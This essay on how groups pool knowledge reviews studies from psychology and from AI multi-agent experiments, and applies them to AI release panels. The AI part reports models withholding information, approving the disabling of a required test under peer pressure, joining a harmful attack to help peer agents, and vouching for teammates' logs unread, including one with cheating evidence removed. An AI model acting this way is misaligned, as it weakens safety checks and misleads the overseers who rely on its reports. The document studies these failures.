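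Adding a dissenter helped some models and hurt others. Telling one of four GPT-4.1 agents to argue against the others raised accuracy from 23% to 49%, while the same instruction lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 89% to 31%. Gemini's agents were already sharing what they knew, and the dissenter apparently disrupted this.

Some models also withhold information even when sharing it would not disadvantage them. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told agents to maximise their group's revenue. Teams using OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while those using the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Small rewards for sharing helped the models that had withheld information.

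The best current models are much better than models that anyone can download at finding out what a colleague knows. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested one model at a time in a small team where a colleague held the deciding fact without realising that it mattered. The model had to keep asking until the fact came out. Five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic succeeded in 88% of these tests, against 30% for the downloadable models. Each model faced only tasks that it could solve alone when given all the facts, so an inability to solve the tasks does not explain the difference.

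The leading models did worse when a colleague with a key fact became upset and withdrew, passing only 45% of those tests. The intelligence officers in Project Looking Glass made a similar mistake when they overlooked the withdrawn man who knew the subject.

### Sixteen colleagues who all agree

Current models still compromise too readily. In Wu and colleagues' negotiation tests, a model had to find the division of supplies with the highest total value for both sides. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the best division, worth 39 points, then accepted one worth 37 when its colleague threatened to walk away. Leading models accepted the colleague's weaker offer in 81% of such runs, though these deals still kept about 95% of the best possible total.

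Some models also give way on safety, which is more serious. In one software task, a colleague asked the model to approve switching off a required test. Claude Opus 5.5 approved in 22% of runs when one colleague asked, and in 43% to 48% when four or more backed the request. When 15 neutral colleagues replaced the 15 supporters, it approved in only 8%, so agreement among its colleagues mattered more than their number. Claude Fable 5.1's approval rate rose from 0% with one colleague to 11% with 16, while two OpenAI models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon never approved. Current models therefore differ a great deal in their susceptibility to a majority, which Asch found in people.

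Agents can also join their colleagues in harmful actions when no one has threatened them or argued for it. Wu and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which found that agents joined in partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) found that teams of agents with assigned roles and a business goal were more effective but less aligned than single agents.

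Models can crowd onto one option even when nobody presses them. In Gao and Bai's hiring experiment, language models were the most biased hirers.

An agent that checks everyone's work might catch such mistakes, but it has to read that work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that errors spread more in teams without central checking. Wu and colleagues asked models to review their teammates' test logs, one of which had evidence of cheating removed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 never gave a false all-clear in teams of up to four. With 16 teammates, they read only some of the logs and still vouched for all of them in 74% of runs. The two OpenAI models read every log. A company that relies on a lead agent's summary of a safety investigation should therefore check which files the agent opened.

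### A model as the dissenter in a human group

A model might help people most by raising the first objection. In the earlier example of five silent reviewers, a reviewer who spoke first would lose her colleagues' goodwill, which a model doesn't need.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tried this with 96 people in 24 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior". The junior's role led them to prefer a different option from the seniors, who appeared to control the junior's bonus. Each group made one decision without AI and another with it. In some groups, a model regularly questioned the majority's view. In others, the junior could also send it private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own.

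The model's own questions raised juniors' rating of their overall experience to 4.9 out of 7, compared with 3.8 without AI. But when the model also passed on their objections, the rating fell to 2.9, and they felt less safe disagreeing. The seniors could dismiss these objections without knowing that a person had made them. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The juniors then had to watch the group ignore their arguments.

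The groups' final choices still matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time. Neither task had a correct answer, so the experiment shows how the juniors felt about the discussion but not whether the model improved the decision.

A team can also use a model to represent people who are absent. In Fulay and Roy's student assembly, students put an imaginary shopkeeper's concerns about cost on their list of questions for an expert panel. But some found the model's suggested questions too general, and one feared that such a tool could become a poor substitute for inviting the people it represents. On a release panel, a model playing a biologist might list standard concerns about pathogens, but its answers would leave out what the company's own biologist saw in the laboratory last week.

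de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, raise the opposite worry, that models may add to the pressure to conform because they write fluently and confidently even when they are wrong. They cite their own earlier experiment, in which people conformed to a smaller majority when it included a language model. Lee's seniors, by contrast, found the model easy to ignore. Both reactions are plausible, since people may welcome a machine's support for what they already think and dismiss its objections because it is a machine. If so, a model will strengthen a majority more easily than it will challenge one.

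A model can also make a panel's opinions more alike before anyone meets. In the earlier example, five independent advisers were each right 70% of the time, and their majority vote was right about 84% of the time. If three of them instead adopt the answer of the same model, which is right 80% of the time, their votes form a majority and the panel's accuracy falls to 80%, even though the model is more accurate than any single adviser. De Jong and colleagues suggest that people form their own views first, then use a model to sharpen their arguments and look for objections. They have not tested the whole sequence, but its first step would let someone record the five opinions before the model influences them.

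## Which procedures make a team use what its members know?

A remedy for one of these failures can be useless against another. For example, a secret ballot can end an Abilene Paradox but can't solve a hidden profile. A company choosing a procedure for its release panel therefore has to decide which failure it fears most, although several remedies are easy enough to combine.

### Getting private facts into the discussion

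The easiest way to get team members to share what only they know is to tell the whole team who knows what. Stasser (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, gave groups of three a murder mystery in which no member had all the important clues. Groups mentioned more of the unshared clues and were more likely to name the culprit when everyone was told who had extra information about each suspect. Telling members individually that they would receive more information about one suspect did not help. So a biologist's colleagues, as well as the biologist herself, need to know that biology is her responsibility and expect to hear from her.

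A related 1995 experiment by Dennis Stewart and Stasser suggests that these announcements also make colleagues take unshared facts more seriously. When groups knew who the experts were, they were more likely to include unshared facts from the discussion in their written record.

On a real panel, everyone already knows the job titles, so the announcement should list the tests each member ran and the documents only that member has read.

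Groups also do better when they think there is an answer to find. In another murder-mystery experiment, *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, some groups believed they had enough evidence to identify the culprit and others believed they did not. When the critical clues were unshared, 67% of the groups that believed they had enough evidence solved the case, compared with 35% of the others. The chair of a release panel can't honestly promise that the evidence will settle whether a model is safe, but she can pick out smaller questions that have answers, such as whether the tests covered the version customers will use.

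Writing down all the facts may help people who cling to their first preference even after reading them all. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* found that individuals were more likely to spot the best option in a hidden profile if they listed and organised all the information about each option. In *Development and testing of an intervention to improve group decision-making effectiveness*, Donovan tested a package of techniques on groups of four students running a fictional film studio. Groups given the package shared more unique information and made better decisions than groups without it, though this comparison can't show which techniques mattered.

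Across 13 studies, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found a correlation of 0.41 between structured discussion and information sharing. A discussion could count as structured if the team was just told to go through all the information before deciding, so a chair can provide some structure without training.

### Choosing members who disagree

Knowing who the experts are may not help a panel that sees nothing to discuss. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates, and varied whether the members disagreed beforehand.

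| Before the discussion | Groups | Found the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All members preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and nobody preferred the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| All members had all the information | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when everybody was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for the unanimous groups, and mentioned 71% of the available information instead of 54%. One unanimous group chose its candidate without mentioning any information. A single dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split.

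Stasser and Titus had found no benefit from disagreement, but they tried to create it by giving members different facts, a method that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues say did not work well. The newer experiment is better evidence that disagreement helps, though about three quarters of the disagreeing groups still failed when no member initially favoured the right candidate.

A company can ask potential panel members for their opinions in private and appoint people who gave different ones, since it can't order its staff to disagree. It should avoid people who are already feuding. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) warn that the benefit of disagreement breaks down quickly as conflict intensifies.

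### Janis's prescriptions and the devil's advocate

Janis proposed nine ways to prevent groupthink, which overlap enough to group together:

- The leader withholds his or her own preference at first and asks every member to raise objections.
- Separate groups work on the same question, and the main group sometimes splits up.
- Members consult trusted colleagues outside the group, and outside experts come in to challenge it.
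- Somebody plays devil's advocate at every meeting.
- The group studies warning signs from its rivals, and holds a "second-chance" meeting to air remaining doubts before it commits itself.

The advice to leaders has the best support, from experiments by Flowers and Leana. Sunstein and Hastie (2015), in *How to defeat groupthink*, give the example of recent chairs of the US Federal Reserve, who reportedly polled their advisory committees before revealing their own preferences. They also cite experiments in which people disclosed far less of what they knew when the goal was to get along than when it was to think critically. A leader's silence helps less if everyone already knows what the leader wants, as Schlesinger knew what Kennedy wanted before the Bay of Pigs.

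Researchers disagree about devil's advocates, people assigned to argue against a plan. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that groups using one perform better than groups that rely on expert advice without conflict. The same is true of dialectical inquiry, in which one side builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions and the two sides debate. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the two methods in 25 groups in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. They found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer.

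The psychologist Charlan Nemeth thinks that role-played dissent is a poor substitute for sincere dissent. In an experiment that she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant discussed a compensation case with other people whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of them shared the participant's view that the compensation should be low. In some versions, a third argued for a high award, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were the same in both cases. When the participants then listed their thoughts, those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly listed more support for their original view, while sincere dissent encouraged people to consider other possibilities.

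Nemeth and her colleagues later tested three kinds of devil's advocate, including one known to believe the position he was assigned to argue. People still produced more and better solutions when they faced a sincere dissenter who had not been assigned the role.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers used different comparisons. Devil's advocates do better than no conflict and worse than real dissenters. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, found the same order in an experiment with 201 employees and managers, where real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from seeking only favourable information. The two may work best together. In Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey's *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups became less inclined to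 keep investing in a losing option when their members really disagreed and one also played devil's advocate.

If everyone on a panel sincerely favours release, the panel has no real dissenter to call on. In an interview with Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth described what the investment firm Finchwood Capital does after it decides to buy a stock. It spends several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and whoever writes the memo has to defend it under questioning. She considers this about as close to real dissent as a procedure can get, but gives no figures on whether it improved the firm's returns. Sunstein and Hastie prefer red teams, some of which try to defeat the plan. A security specialist who spends a week attacking the model will probably teach the panel more than a colleague who has agreed to argue against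 release for ten minutes.

### Imagining that the release has failed

In a premortem, a method popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, the whole team criticises the plan at once, so nobody has to be the dissenter. Before the project starts, the leader announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each member writes down every possible reason, including ones that would normally seem impolite. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, and the manager uses the full list to strengthen the plan. In a military project Klein describes, a member who had been silent until then revealed that the software would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field.

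Klein supported the method with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. People in the experiment gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they imagined that it might. Collins points out in *The premortem* that this result is weaker than Klein's claim that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. A panel that lists 13 dangers instead of ten is better off only if at least one of the extra three is real and worth acting on.

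Collins describes a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students were too confident to begin with.

Gallop and Bischoff (2016) provide better evidence. They gave teams of experienced programme managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Premortem teams found more risks that expert judges considered both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did, and were better at spotting the rare, serious problems that the planners of the real project had missed. In *Improving Planning*, a 2017 thesis, teams that used a premortem made fewer fouls in the task they had planned, without spending longer on planning. But in another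 experiment in the thesis, individuals found about as many problems by imagining a worst case as by using a premortem.

The method can also help people excuse themselves. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot in which 2,345 people predicted sports results or their own performance. Imagining failure made them less overconfident, but they tended to blame the failure on bad luck and other things outside their control, and were no more likely to do anything about it. A release panel might similarly blame an unusually skilled criminal. The chair could then ask what the company did, or failed to do, that let the criminal succeed.

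### Asking for opinions in private

An anonymous poll is the most direct remedy for an Abilene Paradox. In the earlier example of the five silent reviewers, it would have revealed all five objections without anyone losing a colleague's goodwill.

The poll should also ask members to guess how their colleagues will answer. If all five object but each expected at most one other objection, the panel learns that everyone objects and how badly members had misjudged one another. If three object and most members expected about three, they have an ordinary disagreement to discuss.

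A second anonymous poll after the discussion can help distinguish people who have changed their minds from people who have given in.

| Private view before | Private view after | Public vote | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against | Against | For | She is going along with the group |
| Against | For | For | The discussion persuaded her |
| For | Against | For | She heard something worrying but kept quiet about it |

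This can't show whether the discussion persuaded her with good reasons or through the kind of self-deception Janis described. Asking her to write down what changed her mind would help. Anonymity is also limited on a small panel, where a comment about pathogens would identify the biologist, so the poll should ask only for votes and numbers.

If members submit written doubts, a facilitator can read them out without names. *Conviction by proxy*, from Before the Meeting, argues that a group should take such a doubt more seriously than a devil's advocate's objection because a member actually holds it. This is a reasonable guess, but the piece is commentary and doesn't test it. The facilitator should say that a member wrote the objection, since the senior participants in Lee's experiment dismissed real objections that they thought came from an AI.

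There is little direct evidence that polls have corrected false agreement in real committees. The case for them rests mainly on logic and on the fact that they take only a few minutes.

### Writing estimates before talking

Private answers also prevent cascades if everyone commits to an estimate before anyone speaks. The best-known procedure based on this idea is the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Experts answer a question separately. A coordinator then sends them a summary of the answers and reasons, with names removed, and they revise their answers, usually over several rounds.

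In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360. People sometimes move towards the middle only because it is the middle, so the narrower range did not prove that the experts were closer to the truth.

Questions with known answers provide better evidence. A 2001 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than an average of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two.

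The IDEA protocol, which Australian researchers developed, adds a conversation between two rounds of private estimates:

1. Investigate. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible figure, a highest plausible figure and a best estimate.
2. Discuss. A facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names, and the experts talk about why they differ.
3. Estimate. Each expert privately gives revised figures.
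4. Aggregate. The facilitator combines the revised figures, usually as an average with equal weights.

The discussion is especially useful for a mixed panel because it can reveal, for example, that the security specialist estimated the risk over 10,000 attempts while the machine-learning researcher estimated it for a single attempt. The experts don't have to agree on a number afterwards, so nobody is forced to concede.

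The order of the options may matter too. People tend to remember the beginning and end of a list best, so Roy-Stang and Davies suggest giving each policymaker or board member the same options in a different random order.

### Combining the numbers

Suppose seven reviewers put the chance of serious harm at 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 6% and 30%. The mean is about 6.9% and the median is 3%. If the most worried reviewer had said 95%, the mean would rise to about 16% but the median would stay at 3%. Using the median prevents one unreasonable reviewer from distorting the panel's estimate, but it also gives little weight to an expert who is the only one to know something important.

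One alternative is to give more weight to people who have been accurate before. Suppose two advisers make independent errors, with no tendency to guess too high or too low, and their average squared errors are 25 and 100. A simple average of their estimates has a squared error of (25 + 100) ÷ 4, or about 31, which is worse than listening only to the better adviser. The best weights are proportional to 1 divided by each person's squared error, which here means 80% for the better adviser and 20% for the other:

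(0.8² × 25) + (0.2² × 100) = 20

This beats either adviser alone. Bang and Frith recommend taking reliability into account for the same reason, but somebody has to measure it. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that scores experts on test questions whose answers the organiser knows. Good test questions are hard to write for a release panel, because a biologist who is accurate about laboratory work may know little about how often criminals try it. Without a good record of members' accuracy, equal weights are safer. They can also work very well when the members have similar skills. Bang and Frith cite studies in which the majority view of independent doctors was more accurate than the best single doctor at diagnosing skin and breast cancer.

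They also describe a method that can identify a correct minority answer without any record of members' past accuracy. Everyone answers a question and predicts how the others will answer, and the group chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose the question is whether the tests covered the version that customers will get. Four reviewers say yes and expect 90% of the panel to say the same. Three say no because they know that the tests ran without web search, but they expect 70% to say yes because few people have noticed. On average, the panel predicts that 81% will say yes. Only 57% do, so "no" is surprisingly popular and the group chooses it.

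This works when people who know a little-known fact also know that it is little known. It can fail when the minority is wrong, because its members may also predict that few people agree with them.

### One release decision from start to finish

A panel can combine several of these methods in a day. Suppose a company asks seven reviewers to estimate the chance that, within a year of release, someone will use its new model to cause a serious injury that probably would not have happened otherwise. Before anyone gives a number, the company decides how it will act on the median of the revised estimates. It will release the model if the median is below 5%, wait and test the most important disputed reason if it is from 5% to 20%, and not release the model if it is above 20%.

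The reviewers first write down their estimates in private. A facilitator then reads out the numbers, each reviewer explains their estimate, and they all estimate again in private.

| Reviewer | First estimate | Main reason | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researcher | 2% | The model passed the standard tests | 8% |
| Second machine-learning researcher | 2% | Outside testers found nothing serious | 7% |
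| Security specialist | 6% | Customers will have web search from the first day | 15% |
| Biologist | 30% | With web search on, the model solved a laboratory problem that it had failed in the tests | 20% |
| Lawyer | 3% | A rival's similar model has caused no known incident | 10% |
| Criminologist | 4% | Few people who want to cause this kind of harm ever try | 6% |
| Monitoring engineer | 1% | A filter blocks most dangerous requests | 4% |
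| Median | 3% | | 8% |
| Mean | 6.9% | | 10% |

The biologist's colleagues raised their estimates after hearing her fact, especially once the security specialist explained that every customer would have web search. The biologist lowered her own estimate because she had not known about the filter. The revised median was 8%, so the company waited and repeated the biology tests with web search on. It would have released the model based on the first median, which was 3%.

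The mean of those first numbers would have led the company to wait. A manager who could choose between the mean and the median after seeing the estimates could get whichever answer she wanted, so the company has to choose between them before anyone writes down an estimate.

The biologist still thinks the plan is too weak, so she writes a short dissent. She puts the risk at 20% and objects that the company tested its filter only on requests in English. She would lower her estimate below 5% if the filter also caught at least 95% of dangerous requests in other languages. The company now knows what to test next, and whoever reviews the decision in a year can see that she raised the problem and whether she was right.

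### Estimating AI risk in practice

Some researchers already use structured elicitation on AI risk. In 2025 Malcolm Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI published a pilot study in which experts used Cybench, a set of hacking challenges for AI models, to estimate how a model that could solve them would affect the chance of a successful cyberattack. Such estimates address a common gap in risk assessments, since test scores measure what a model can do but not how much harm will follow. In December of that year, a larger SaferAI study divided nine kinds of cyberattack into steps and used a Delphi study to estimate how much AI would help with them. The researchers also had language models play the part of experts. These extra opinions are easy to collect, but copies of one model are likely to share the same mistakes.

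The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, about human-caused epidemics. The median expert put the annual chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to about 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted certain safeguards. Policymakers can use estimates like these to see which safeguards the experts think are worth having.

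Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Asking the experts separately could not correct a mistake that most of them shared, but the study defined the threshold precisely enough for tests to expose the mistake.

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, describes major disagreements among experts rather than trying to settle them. About 100 experts contributed to its first full edition in January 2025, with advice from a panel nominated by 30 countries and several international organisations, but the writers control the content. The 2025 edition explains, for example, that some experts consider loss of control over AI implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it has a modest likelihood but deserves attention because it would be so severe. The second edition, published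 in February 2026, reports that some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others expect large falls in employment and wages.

This keeps a minority view from disappearing into an average and shows readers the reasons for it. But "some experts" could mean five people or 50. The report could fix this by polling its contributors anonymously and publishing the spread of their answers, as long as it explained that contributors are not a random sample of the field.

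### Time, ritual and leaders who have already decided

If seven reviewers each spend a day on a decision, at $1,500 per person, the company pays $10,500. That is worthwhile if the procedure has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a $10.5 million mistake. The delay may cost far more than the salaries, especially when a rival is about to launch, and a Delphi study with several rounds can take weeks. Companies will therefore be tempted to save the full procedure for new models and give updates only a quick check. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o was an update, so even the quick check should include a private poll.

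Any procedure can also become a ritual. James Thomson, who worked in President Johnson's government, recalled that when George Ball, a senior State Department official, began to express doubts about the Vietnam War, his colleagues encouraged him to become their in-house devil's advocate. They listened to him politely, felt that they had given the other side a fair hearing, and continued to escalate the war. Ball was sincere, but the role made it easier to discount his objections.

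A company can check whether its own reviews have also become a formality by counting how often estimates change after discussion and how often a review delays a release. If 30 reviews in a row change nothing, either all the models were safe or the reviews are a formality. Repeating a few reviews with a different panel would help the company tell which.

None of these methods can force a leader to listen. OpenAI's executives heard their employees' warnings about security and kept to the schedule, and better estimates might not have changed their minds. Whistleblower laws protect some employees who take a warning further, but only in limited circumstances. A company's board can approve the decision rule in advance, receive every written dissent directly, and require the chief executive to answer each one in writing before a release. The chief executive may still overrule the panel, but would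 have to explain to the board why a risk of 8% was acceptable when the company's limit was 5%.
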